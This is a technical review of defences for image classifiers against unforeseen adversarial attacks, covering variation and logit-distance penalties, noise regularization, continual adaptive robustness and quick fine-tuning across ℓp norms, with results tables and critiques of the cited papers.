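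A smaller gap in loss does not always mean higher accuracy. The penalized network's loss starts higher, at 1.26 instead of 0.93, because its predictions are less confident. Halving all of a network's logits would halve its variation and usually make its loss grow more slowly under attack, but its answers would stay the same.

The ℓ∞ network's results against ℓ2 attacks fit this pattern. The penalty reduced the loss gap for ℓ2 targets but did not improve accuracy within an ℓ2 radius of 1, which averaged 24.67% without the penalty and 24.59% with it over three runs. This is possibly because an ℓ2 ball of this size lets an attacker change a single input value by its whole range, about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Features that barely change within the ℓ∞ limit could still change a lot under such an attack.

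In other cases the measurement leaves no room for a gain. Accuracy against Recolor and the source together cannot exceed accuracy against the source alone, and for the ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10 these two accuracies were already equal without the penalty.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues retested the penalty on WRN-28-10 with twelve attacks, using a one-step search for variation and λ = 0.2. With an ℓ2 source, union accuracy rose from 0.10% to 5.40%, average accuracy over the twelve attacks rose from 44.25% to 48.94%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. With an ℓ∞ source, union accuracy rose from 1.31% to 5.08%, but average accuracy rose by less than two points, and accuracy fell under four of the attacks. The largest drop, from 75.94% to 71.72%, was under the glitch attack, which does little damage. A three-point fall in clean accuracy probably explains most of this drop.

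The penalty looks better on union accuracy than on average accuracy, because union accuracy depends mostly on the attack the network handles worst. For these networks that attack is StAdv, which is also where the penalty tends to help most.

### Penalties on other sources

The choice of training attack also matters. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small StAdv warps and tested it on larger ones. With λ = 1, accuracy on the larger warps rose from 12.62% to 31.09%, but accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 rose only from 3.57% to 5.83%.

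For a network trained on Recolor examples, the penalty raised accuracy against the source attack from 39.11% to 72.92%. The unpenalized network was weaker because it had overfit to a short attack search, which the penalty largely prevented. Much of the gain therefore came from learning the source threat model properly. Robustness to StAdv remained close to zero.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which trains on altered images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS measures how differently a neural network responds to two images, and it matches human judgement better than pixel distances do. The LPIPS threat model covers many kinds of small visible change, so PAT was already one of the strongest defences against unforeseen attacks.

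Dai and colleagues added the variation penalty to PAT and called the result PAT-VR. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and computed LPIPS with AlexNet, a small early image network. They searched for two distant points much as before, applying a growing penalty whenever either point went beyond the LPIPS radius. In the table, LPA is a strong attack that searches within an LPIPS radius of 0.5, and the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks have radii of 8/255 and 1. All figures are percentages.

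| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Recolor | Union of these four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, radius 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| PAT-VR, radius 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| PAT, radius 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| PAT-VR, radius 1, λ = 0.1 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

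At radius 0.5, the penalty raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% but lowered accuracy against both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks by more than seven points. The gain appeared suddenly, since union accuracy was only 3.7% at λ = 0.05. At radius 1, union accuracy rose by one point, which is too small a change to mean much without repeated runs.

PAT-VR at radius 0.5 nearly matches the union accuracy of PAT at radius 1, and its clean accuracy is 13.5 percentage points higher. Here, adding the penalty improved robustness with much less loss of clean accuracy than enlarging the source threat model.

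The LPA result at radius 0.5 has a different interpretation because LPA searches the threat model the network trained on. PAT trains with a faster, weaker version of LPA, and the unpenalized network withstood the full version on only 2.2% of images. As with Recolor, the penalty seems to have stopped the network from fitting to a weak search.

### Does the penalty work for the reason the bound gives?

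The bound explains the gains as a result of lower source variation, but the penalty might work for a more general reason. Perhaps any training that makes a network's outputs change less around the data would help, whether or not it uses the source threat model.

Dai and colleagues (2025) found some support for the link between variation and loss. They fine-tuned ℓ2-trained networks against StAdv for 25 epochs, tracking how far the two attacks moved the logits and how much higher the loss was under attack than on clean images. The two quantities rose and fell together, and both were lower when training included a penalty. This evidence is weakened because both quantities also grow when a network produces larger logits, and both increased over training.

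The evidence that the source threat model matters is weaker still. When Dai and colleagues replaced the search for distant points with random noise, which was not confined to the source threat model, the ℓ2 network's union accuracy over the twelve attacks was 6.23%, slightly higher than the 5.40% they got with the variation penalty. Their results for networks trained on the snow attack are also hard to explain with the bound. With λ = 0.2, penalizing variation under snow raised accuracy against StAdv from 0.01% to 29.86%, although there is no obvious reason why reducing variation under snow should limit the response to warping. This was a single run, however, and weaker penalties had almost no effect.

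Not every form of smoothing works against unforeseen attacks. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, already pushes a network to give altered images the same predictions as clean ones. But a ResNet-18 that Dai and colleagues trained with TRADES on ℓ2 examples had only 1.89% accuracy when the attacker could also use StAdv. Adding the variation penalty raised this to 42.05% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.79% to 79.81%.

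Some of the apparent gain against StAdv could also come from the attack becoming weaker. StAdv searches for a warp that pushes the logits towards a wrong answer while staying smooth. The penalty cut the ℓ2 network's source variation from 0.78 to 0.20. If its logits shrank overall, smoothness would carry more weight in the search, and the attack would produce gentler warps. Multiplying the penalized network's logits by a constant and repeating the attack would test this, since the scaling wouldn't change the network's prediction for any given image.

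The gains against larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls are smaller but more trustworthy. Dai and colleagues measured them with AutoAttack, which is less sensitive to the scale of the logits. Its gradient-free Square Attack found no failures that the other attacks had missed, so the penalty probably did not merely hide the gradients from the attacker.

A more direct test of the bound's explanation would use a pair of threat models with no expansion function, such as a source limited to the top half of each image and a target that covers the whole image. The bound does not imply that penalizing source variation would help there. If robustness in the bottom half improved anyway, more general smoothing would have to be the cause.

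Another useful test would compare networks trained with different penalties but the same clean accuracy and the same source variation relative to logit size. If the bound's explanation is right, these networks should lose similar amounts of robustness when the attack changes. If the ones trained with random noise lost much less, source variation would be a poor guide to what protects a network.

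## Penalizing distance from the clean input, and cheaper noise penalties

Variation regularization compares two altered versions of an image with each other. Dai and colleagues (2025) instead compared each altered version with the clean image. This change gives a bound that holds for any two attacks and a penalty that requires searching for only one point. It also leads to penalties that take less compute because they use random noise instead of a search.

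### A bound for any two attacks

Take two threat models A and B, neither of which has to contain the other. For a model f that turns an image into logits, let d(x, A) be the farthest that an attacker limited to A can move the logits from their clean position:

d(x, A) = max over x′ in A(x) of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂

Suppose that the loss is Lipschitz in the logits with constant ρ and always lies between 0 and M. Theorem 3.1 of the paper then says that, for n images drawn independently, with probability at least 1 − p,

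L(f, A) − L(f, B) ≤ ρ · (1/n) Σᵢ [ d(xᵢ, A) + d(xᵢ, B) ] + D, where D = M · √( ln(2/p) / 2n )

Dai and colleagues adapted it from a result by Nern, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, which dealt with a single attack. The proof is short:

1. For one image x, let a be the worst input in A(x) and b the worst input in B(x). Their losses differ by at most ρ‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂.
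2. By the triangle inequality, going from f(a) to f(b) directly is no longer than going through the clean logits f(x). The distance is therefore at most ‖f(a) − f(x)‖₂ + ‖f(b) − f(x)‖₂.
3. These two lengths cannot exceed d(x, A) and d(x, B).
4. Averaging over the n images bounds the gap on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value, adds the term D.

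Corollary 3.2 uses the same right-hand side as an upper bound on a different gap, between the loss when the attacker may choose from both A and B and the loss on clean images. The proof supports a slightly tighter bound than the corollary states. Because the attacker uses only one alteration per image, the larger of the two distances could replace their sum.

A defender who knows only A can use a penalty to reduce d(x, A) directly, but not d(x, B), which depends on an unforeseen attack. The theorem's bound on the gap can therefore stay large unless lowering d(x, A) also lowers d(x, B). Expansion functions linked the two distances in the earlier theory, but the new theorem has no replacement for them.

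### The sampling term and the assumptions

For CIFAR-10's training set (n = 50,000) and 95% confidence (p = 0.05), D is about 0.6% of the maximum loss M. This is too small for Theorem 3.1, because the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality with a range of M, while the difference between two losses can run from −M to M, a range of 2M. Correcting this doubles the term to about 1.2%. The corollary needs no correction, because an attack that may leave the image unchanged can never lower the loss, so the range there is M.

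The assumptions about the loss are harder to satisfy. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz but has no maximum. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, does have one. But the 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz, so neither loss meets both conditions.

Capping the cross-entropy fixes the problem by giving the loss a maximum, and the capped loss keeps the Lipschitz constant √2. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so with a cap of ln 2, the error rate is at most the average capped loss divided by ln 2.

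The images in the sum must also be independent of the trained model. Training images are not, because the network's parameters were fitted to them and a penalty makes the logit distances small on those images in particular. A defender who wants a valid bound should measure the distances on fresh images. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the corrected sampling term is about 2.7% of M, which is still small compared with the logit distances.

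The theorem also compares two attacks only on one fixed model. Dai and colleagues leave comparisons between a model before an update and the same model afterwards to future work.

### Adversarial ℓ2 regularization

The penalty that follows from the theorem is adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR). Added to adversarial training on a source threat model S, it gives the objective

min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of loss(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ · max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of ‖f(x′) − f(xᵢ)‖₂ ]

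The "ℓ2" in the name refers to the distance between logits, and the source threat model can be any kind. For warps or colour changes, Dai and colleagues reused each attack's own search but replaced the classification loss with the logit distance. They searched for only one step to save time.

For every image, the ALR term is at least half the VR term and at most equal to it. The upper bound holds because the clean image belongs to S(x), so the pairs of images that VR maximizes over include every pair used in ALR. The lower bound follows from the triangle inequality. The distance between the logits of any two altered images is at most the sum of their distances from the clean logits, and neither of those distances exceeds the ALR term.

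If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the VR term is exactly twice the ALR term for linear features and an ordinary ball, because the two most distant points lie on opposite sides of the clean image. If deep networks behaved similarly, VR would act like ALR with twice the weight. The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. Over twelve attacks, networks trained on ℓ2 examples had a union accuracy of 0.72% with VR at λ = 0.05 and 0.74% with ALR at λ = 0.1. Doubling both weights gave 1.92% with VR and 1.78% with ALR.

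### How ALR differs from TRADES

Penalizing distance from the clean output is an older idea. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), minimizes

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) stands for the model's class probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. TRADES applies the classification loss to the clean image and leaves robustness to the second term. ALR keeps the classification loss on the attacked image and adds its penalty on top.

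The choice of distance matters most when the model is confident. Suppose an attack on a two-class model changes the logits from (10, 0) to (20, 0). The probabilities hardly change and the KL divergence is only about 0.0004, so TRADES barely penalizes the change. ALR penalizes the full logit distance of 10. This change does no harm under the source attack, but it shows that the logits are sensitive to small changes in the input, and another attack might push them the other way.

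TRADES alone does little for robustness at other attack strengths. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* tests TRADES with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD. With the stronger of two penalty weights, TRADES had 81.92% clean accuracy and 41.50% accuracy against attacks within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training at that radius had 84.07% and 43.10%, and was also more accurate at the three smaller radii tested. The weaker penalty raised TRADES's clean accuracy to 91.49% but reduced its accuracy at 8/255 to 3.31%.

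### Penalties from random noise

Even a one-step search takes extra computation, so Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the worst alteration with a random one. The penalty becomes λ‖f(x + z) − f(x)‖₂, where z is noise newly drawn for each image. In uniform regularization (UR), each number in z is drawn uniformly from the range −σ to σ. In Gaussian regularization (GR), it is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

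For a linear model f(x) = Wx, an attacker limited to an ℓ2 ball of radius ε can move the logits by up to ε times the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W stretches any direction. ALR therefore shrinks that value. Gaussian noise with variance σ² per coordinate moves the logits by a mean squared distance of σ² times the sum of all the squared singular values, so GR shrinks the average stretch but can leave a large stretch in one direction, which an attacker would look for.

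Noise must also be much longer than an attack to have a similar effect. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2, the value in the main experiments, has a typical ℓ2 length of 11 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than 20 times the usual attack radius of 0.5. Yet because the noise is spread over 3,072 numbers, it moves a single linear feature less than the worst attack of length 0.5.

The uniform noise was probably smaller than the stated σ = 2, or on a pixel scale other than 0 to 1. On a 0-to-1 scale, noise with σ = 2 would have a typical length of 64 and hide the image. A network heavily penalized for reacting to it could hardly keep the clean accuracy that Dai and colleagues report.

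### Results against twelve attacks

Dai and colleagues tested ALR and the noise penalties against the same twelve attacks as VR, again with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The attacks are ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, Recolor and eight from the unforeseen-attack suite. The table gives percent accuracy, and the average and union cover all twelve attacks.

| Source | Penalty | Clean | Source attack | StAdv | Recolor | Average | Union |
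|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.08 | 70.02 | 0.79 | 33.69 | 44.25 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | VR, λ = 0.2 | 89.99 | 70.38 | 13.41 | 48.99 | 48.94 | 5.40 |
| ℓ2 | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 89.57 | 70.29 | 17.44 | 51.04 | 48.92 | 5.94 |
| ℓ2 | UR, λ = 5 | 88.34 | 66.66 | 26.22 | 60.22 | 49.16 | 6.23 |
| ℓ2 | GR, λ = 0.5 | 86.89 | 68.19 | 16.54 | 58.32 | 49.33 | 4.18 |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.53 | 50.98 | 6.34 | 56.27 | 48.66 | 1.31 |
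| ℓ∞ | VR, λ = 0.2 | 82.58 | 51.53 | 18.98 | 62.12 | 50.50 | 5.08 |
| ℓ∞ | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 83.18 | 51.47 | 19.50 | 61.02 | 50.02 | 5.52 |
| ℓ∞ | UR, λ = 5 | 78.04 | 40.59 | 42.25 | 70.00 | 51.63 | 8.36 |
| ℓ∞ | GR, λ = 0.5 | 80.65 | 46.12 | 34.57 | 70.49 | 52.06 | 6.28 |

Every penalty raised union accuracy, but it stayed below 9% in all cases. The differences between VR, ALR and uniform noise for the ℓ2 source are too small to rank them, since each figure comes from one training run.

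The methods differ more clearly in how much accuracy they lose. With the ℓ2 source, ALR lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and left accuracy against the source attack unchanged, while uniform noise lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and source accuracy by 3.4. With the ℓ∞ source, uniform noise gave the best union accuracy in the table but lost 7.5 points on clean images and 10.4 against the attack used in training, which makes it a poor choice for a defender who expects mostly that attack.

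Almost nine-tenths of the ℓ2 network's average gain from uniform noise came from two attacks, StAdv and Recolor. Accuracy fell by two points against ℓ∞ attacks and by nearly three against the glitch attack.

Noise strength works much like λ. Raising either one increased union accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images and on the source attack.

### A stronger penalty and its cost

Dai and colleagues also tested regularized networks on a shorter list of attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and Recolor. In the table, the first row uses ALR with λ = 1 and the others use λ = 0.5. The ImageNette networks are ResNet-18, with an ℓ2 radius of 1, and the rest are WRN-28-10. Each cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

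| Data | Source | Clean | Source attack | StAdv | Union of four | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 91.17 → 89.43 | 69.70 → 69.84 | 2.08 → 48.23 | 1.24 → 31.27 | 8.68 → 17.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 85.93 → 83.18 | 51.44 → 51.49 | 14.87 → 34.78 | 11.90 → 29.87 | 7.52 → 11.12 |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 90.22 → 89.76 | 83.95 → 84.41 | 10.65 → 28.23 | 3.16 → 18.01 | 1.71 → 2.15 |
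| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 82.52 → 81.52 | 56.94 → 59.62 | 61.32 → 60.51 | 50.32 → 52.92 | 1.70 → 2.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 67.75 → 63.53 | 41.65 → 42.88 | 4.21 → 6.16 | 2.34 → 4.37 | 14.85 → 21.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 60.95 → 55.36 | 27.61 → 28.01 | 9.92 → 11.25 | 7.45 → 8.62 | 16.33 → 23.75 |

The first row shows the paper's most striking result. A network that had never trained on warps went from withstanding StAdv on one image in fifty to almost one in two, while its clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

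That figure probably overstates the network's robustness, because the four-attack test seems to have used a weaker search for warps. The penalized ℓ∞ network has a clean accuracy of 83.18% in both tests, so it is almost certainly the same network. Its accuracy against StAdv was 34.78% in the four-attack test but only 19.50% in the twelve-attack test. The gain is real in both tests, but the difference between the 31.27% union accuracy and the 5.94% in the twelve-attack test should not be attributed to a larger λ.

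The penalty helped much less on CIFAR-100, where it raised union accuracy by about two points for the ℓ2 source and one for the ℓ∞ source, and lowered clean accuracy by four to six points. On ImageNette, the ℓ∞ network was already fairly robust to all four attacks, and the penalty lowered its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 78.39% to 72.69%.

The doubling of training time in the first row is also doubtful. Dai and colleagues count only the time up to each network's best epoch, so a network that peaks later appears slower to train. Elsewhere in the same paper, two networks with the same accuracies as these took 8.35 and 11.15 hours, an increase of about a third. That is closer to the expected increase, because a one-step search adds about three passes through the network to the eleven that adversarial training already makes for each update.

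Penalizing the features just before the last layer worked less well than penalizing the logits. With λ = 5 on CIFAR-10 and the ℓ2 source, union accuracy over the four attacks was 20.16% and clean accuracy fell to 83.70%. A version of the theorem covers this case, but its bound is multiplied by the last layer's largest singular value, so the penalty has the same loophole as VR on that layer.

### Training on attacks other than ℓ2 and ℓ∞

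Dai and colleagues repeated the initial training with each of the twelve attacks as the source. At λ = 0.5, ALR raised average accuracy for every source except StAdv, where it fell from 34.24% to 34.11%. Union accuracy stayed below 0.1% for eight of the twelve sources, so a penalty does not make up for a poor choice of training attack.

The scaling argument for an expansion function fails for the StAdv network because its source is a set of warps. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect ALR to help against ℓ2 attacks here, and accuracy against them fell slightly with ALR, from 5.48% to 5.35%. Uniform noise with λ = 2 raised that accuracy to 38.42% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.12% to 82.80%.

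Training on snow gave the same pattern. Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks was 0.05% without a penalty, 0.53% with ALR and 26.34% with uniform noise at λ = 0.5. However, the noise also cut accuracy against snow from 92.02% to 79.60%.

These results help distinguish two explanations of why the penalties work. ALR restrains the logits only along the changes that the source attack can make, and often helps only against those changes. Random noise has a component in every direction, so it restrains the network more broadly but loses some accuracy against the source attack. The distinction isn't perfect, since ALR raised accuracy against StAdv from zero to 27.92% on a network trained with the kaleidoscope attack, which the bound doesn't obviously explain.

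### Earlier alternatives

*Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) had already penalized differences between a network's outputs at randomly perturbed copies of an image. It used no adversarial training and tested the trained networks on several kinds of attack. The noise penalties above combine a similar term with adversarial training on one known attack.

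*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) instead trains a network to become less confident as an alteration grows, and to reject inputs on which its confidence is low. To succeed, an unforeseen attack then has to make the network both wrong and confident. This suits a system that can pass rejected inputs to a person, but rejecting an input doesn't recover the right answer.

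### Attacks of varying strength

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* addresses the narrower problem where only the attack's strength is unknown. It proposes a network that takes the attack's ℓ∞ radius as a second input. A small added module encodes the radius as sines and cosines, then uses them to compute a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features. Training draws radii at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0. The module adds 4.6% to the parameters of a ResNet-18.

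With the correct radius as input, this network had 93.85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.16% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. Separate networks trained for each condition had 95.09% and 43.10%. The single network also did better than any of the fixed-radius networks at 5, 6 and 7/255, radii it had not seen in training.

The paper claims that the conditional network also matches or beats the specialists under AutoAttack, but its figures contradict this. At 8/255, the conditional ResNet-18 kept 25.28% accuracy, compared with 31.29% for the network trained at that radius. For WRN-28-10, the figures were 24.47% and 37.51%. PGD evidently missed many of the conditional network's failures, which puts its lead in the other comparisons in doubt.

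A real defender would not know the radius either. With the input fixed at 8/255, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy dropped to 87.44%, still above the 84.07% of ordinary adversarial training at that radius. With the input fixed at zero, its accuracy against PGD at 8/255 was only 11.68%, so a defender who guesses too low loses most of the protection. All the image experiments use perturbations within ℓ∞ balls, so they provide no evidence about warps or colour changes.

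## What a defender who can update the model should achieve

Even with a penalty, networks trained on a single attack failed on more than 90% of images when the attacker could choose among twelve attacks. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue from similar results that researchers should judge a defence by both its robustness at release and how quickly it recovers from a new attack.

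They reason that nobody can list every alteration that leaves an image's meaning unchanged, so attackers will eventually find one that the defender missed. If the model never changes, attackers can keep using that alteration indefinitely. In face authentication, for example, an impostor may get in once through an unexpected change in lighting, but the defender can limit how long the trick works by updating the model. Security engineers use the term "resilience" for this ability to recover from disruption.

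### The benchmark behind the argument

The main evidence comes from Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), who tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models in *MultiRobustBench*. They used nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and no model had trained on all of them. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so they scored each model with a competitiveness ratio:

100 × (the model's accuracy under the attack) / (the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack)

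The best average ratio was 67.76, but no model had a ratio above 3.30 on its worst attack. The position paper calls this "3.3% robustness". The model's accuracy must be below 3.3%, because the ratio is relative to a ResNet-18 that does not classify every attacked image correctly. If the ResNet-18 had 40% accuracy, a ratio of 3.30 would mean 1.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

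The model with the 3.30 ratio combined perceptual adversarial training with variation regularization. Perceptual adversarial training alone gave a ratio of 3.04, so the regularization made little difference on this measure. Extra synthetic training images raised the average ratio but left the worst one about the same, and longer training raised the average but lowered the worst.

The test is harsh because its ℓ2 attacks reach a radius of 2.5, five times the usual radius. A defender who expects only small changes would see better results.

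Newer work does not directly update this figure. The best union accuracy in the twelve-attack test from 2025 was 8.36%, but that test used fewer attacks at one strength each and measured accuracy instead of a ratio, so the two figures cannot show whether defences have improved. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still cites the 2023 benchmark and ranks worst-case robustness to many attacks as the field's most important gap.

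The benchmark shows that the defences of the time failed against some attacks they had not trained on, but it does not rule out a single model that could resist them all. The case for updating also depends on whether learning about an attack helps, and the earlier ResNet-18 experiments suggest it does. Training directly on the four target attacks gave more than twice the union accuracy of the best penalized network not trained on them.

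Malware detection gives similar evidence. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained detectors against attackers who had a limited set of ways to alter a program, then gradually added more. Detectors trained with either of the two methods it compared became less robust as the attackers' options grew, and the paper concluded that adversarial training must keep up with attackers' capabilities. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same case for language models, but warns that defences trained on a stream of new attacks need a lot of computing power.

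### Continual adaptive robustness

Dai and colleagues formalized the idea as a goal, continual adaptive robustness (CAR). Its definition starts with the knowledge set K(t), which contains every attack the defender knows about at time t. The set never shrinks, because old attacks remain usable.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues restated the goal using the loss under the worst known attack. If hₜ is the model in use at time t and P(x) is the altered input that attack P produces from x, this loss is

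L(hₜ, t) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over P in K(t) of loss(hₜ(P(x)), y) ]

The defender also sets two tolerances, δ_known and the larger δ_unknown, and a grace period Δt. A defence achieves CAR if it meets these conditions at all times:

- If the defender learned of any attack less than Δt ago, L(hₜ, t) is at most δ_unknown.
- Otherwise, L(hₜ, t) is at most δ_known.

From release onward, the model must keep the loss on each new attack below the looser tolerance, δ_unknown, because the defender has had no time to respond when the attack enters the knowledge set. A penalty such as ALR can help with this, and updating the model helps bring the loss back below δ_known within the time allowed. Continual robust training, which fine-tunes the model after each new attack, is one way to pursue both goals.

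The 2024 definition also required the model to stay accurate on clean inputs at all times, and to keep its loss within the looser tolerance when attackers have an attack that the defender does not know about. The defender could combine attacks by taking the average loss over them, the worst case for each image, or the worst sequence of attacks applied to the same image. For security, Dai and colleagues favour the last two because an attacker will probably keep using any weakness that works.

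### A worked timeline

Suppose a defender measures loss as the share of test images on which at least one known attack succeeds. The defender sets δ_known at 50%, δ_unknown at 80% and the grace period at seven days. The table shows two hypothetical defences over the first 60 days after release.

| Day | Event | Loss of defence A | Loss of defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release, with only ℓ2 attacks known | 40% | 30% |
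| 30 | Researchers publish a warping attack | 72% | 78% |
| 33 | A's update is ready | 47% | 78% |
| 37 | The grace period ends | 47% | 78% |
| 42 | B's retrained model is ready | 47% | 40% |

Defence A achieves CAR. Defence B is more robust at release and at the end, but it fails because its loss stays above 50% for five days after the grace period.

A fast update must also preserve the robustness the model already had. Suppose A's update had cut the success rate of warping to 35% but let ℓ2 attacks succeed on 60% of images. The loss over both attacks would be at least 60%, and A would also fail.

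### When the defender sees only attacked inputs

CAR assumes that the defender learns how a new attack works, for example from a published paper or the company's security team. The defender can then run the attack on the original training images, whose labels are known, and train on the results.

Adversarial resilience, the broader goal in the position paper, drops this assumption. The defender sees only the inputs people send to the model, some of which attackers have altered. Without the correct labels or original images, the defender cannot compute the usual training loss or measure how far an attack moved the logits. The defender may also have only a few examples of the new attack, while adversarial training usually needs many. Attackers could also send misleading inputs to corrupt the next update, which is known as poisoning.

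Resilience is stricter than CAR in two ways. The model must stay within δ_known on older attacks even while it recovers from a new one, whereas CAR relaxes the tolerance for all attacks during the grace period. Recovery time is also measured from when attackers acquire the new attack, so it includes the time the defender takes to notice it. Dai and colleagues proposed CAR as a simpler problem to solve first and left open which assumptions would make full resilience possible.

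### Retraining from scratch or never updating

A defender could retrain a new model on all known attacks each time the list grows. The main difficulty is finishing within the grace period. Dai and colleagues compared two ways to do this for four attacks on CIFAR-10, using WRN-28-10. Training on the most damaging attack for each image took 61.1 hours and gave 37.44% union accuracy. Picking one attack at random for each batch took 13.2 hours and gave 30.76%. These times again count training only up to each network's best epoch, so a real defender might wait longer. In the same study, one regularized fine-tuning update took about three hours.

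Even 61 hours would fit within a grace period of a week, so retraining is a realistic option for small images and a short list of attacks. It gets harder as the images get larger or the list gets longer. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a smaller network on 21 attacks. This took 13.1 hours on average when every step used all the attacks, and 40 minutes when each step used one picked at random.

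On CIFAR-10, the two methods had almost the same average accuracy (51.46% and 51.41%), but the faster method may still be less safe. In the four-attack comparison above, average accuracy was also nearly equal (54.18% and 54.27%), yet random selection lowered union accuracy by almost seven points.

The opposite strategy is to train the most general defence available and never change it. This needs no grace period but makes δ_known hard to meet, because the model must eventually resist every new attack as well as if the defender had trained on it.

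On the same four attacks, a fixed model, the WRN-28-10 trained only on ℓ2 attacks with ALR, had slightly higher union accuracy than the network retrained with random selection, and its clean accuracy was three points higher. However, that test probably overstated its robustness, and a similar network did much worse against twelve attacks. A fixed model may therefore do well against one new attack and still fail badly against a later one.

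### Delays, secret attacks and arbitrary tolerances

A defender cannot start an update before noticing the attack. Suppose attackers in the timeline had been using the warp since day 10. The 2025 definition of CAR would not count those 20 days, because the attack was not yet in the knowledge set. Under adversarial resilience, recovery would be due by day 17, and both defences would fail. Dai and colleagues suggest using a detector to find suspicious inputs and asking people to label a few of them, but point out that the detector would then have to withstand attacks too.

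Attackers may also keep a method secret indefinitely. The 2024 definition covers this case by requiring the loss to stay within δ_unknown, but the defender cannot check this without knowing the attack. The best available substitute is to test the model on known attacks left out of training.

Read literally, that definition also has a loophole. Its strict tolerance applies only when attackers have no secret attacks, so a single secret attack relaxes the requirement for every known attack too. The 2025 definition removes this loophole but has a similar one. If the grace period is seven days and the defender learns of a new attack every six days, the strict tolerance never applies. Applying δ_known to every attack the defender has known about for longer than the grace period would close both loopholes.

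Another objection is that the tolerances are arbitrary. Dai and colleagues leave them to each application, so a defender could choose values loose enough for almost any model to pass. Strict values could exclude almost every model. Even the best of the retrained networks above failed on 62.56% of images when the attacker could choose among four attacks the network had trained on, so none would meet the 50% tolerance in the timeline.

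Researchers could report the loss at several times after each new attack, which would avoid choosing one set of values. They could also compare the model with one trained directly on that attack, as the competitiveness ratio does. The position paper calls for a standard benchmark that includes the time each update takes, and warns that a fixed order of attacks could favour some defences over others.

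A score averaged over time can hide a serious failure. Over the 60 days of the timeline, defence B has an average loss of 42.6% and defence A has 44.75%, so B looks better even though attackers could fool it on 78% of images for 12 of those days. CAR avoids this problem because its conditions apply at every moment, but other evaluations of updated models use such averages. For example, *More Is Never Less* (2026) evaluates malware detectors that are retrained every month. One of its tests pools attack success over 30 months. If the same number of attacks took place each month, a month in which every attack succeeded would raise the pooled rate by at most 3.3 percentage points.

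## Fine-tuning a robust model to a new threat model in a few epochs

A defender can continue training the released model, which already resists some attacks, instead of retraining from scratch. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) started with networks that resisted attacks in one norm, such as ℓ∞, and fine-tuned them to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This took only three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

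Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), saves more time by never training on ℓ2 attacks, a choice they based on a geometric argument about linear classifiers.

### Why two norms can cover a third

On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii, 8/255 and 0.5, and an ℓ1 radius of 12. With these radii, none of the three balls contains another. The ℓ1 limit lets an attacker change 12 of an image's 3,072 numbers by their full range, or spread the same total change over more of them.

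Suppose a classifier withstands every alteration in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. If we know nothing else about it, this guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the two. The shortest way out of the union is to change one number by slightly more than 8/255 and spread the remaining ℓ1 change, about 11.97, evenly over the other 3,071 numbers. The ℓ2 length of this alteration is

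√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) ) ≈ 0.218

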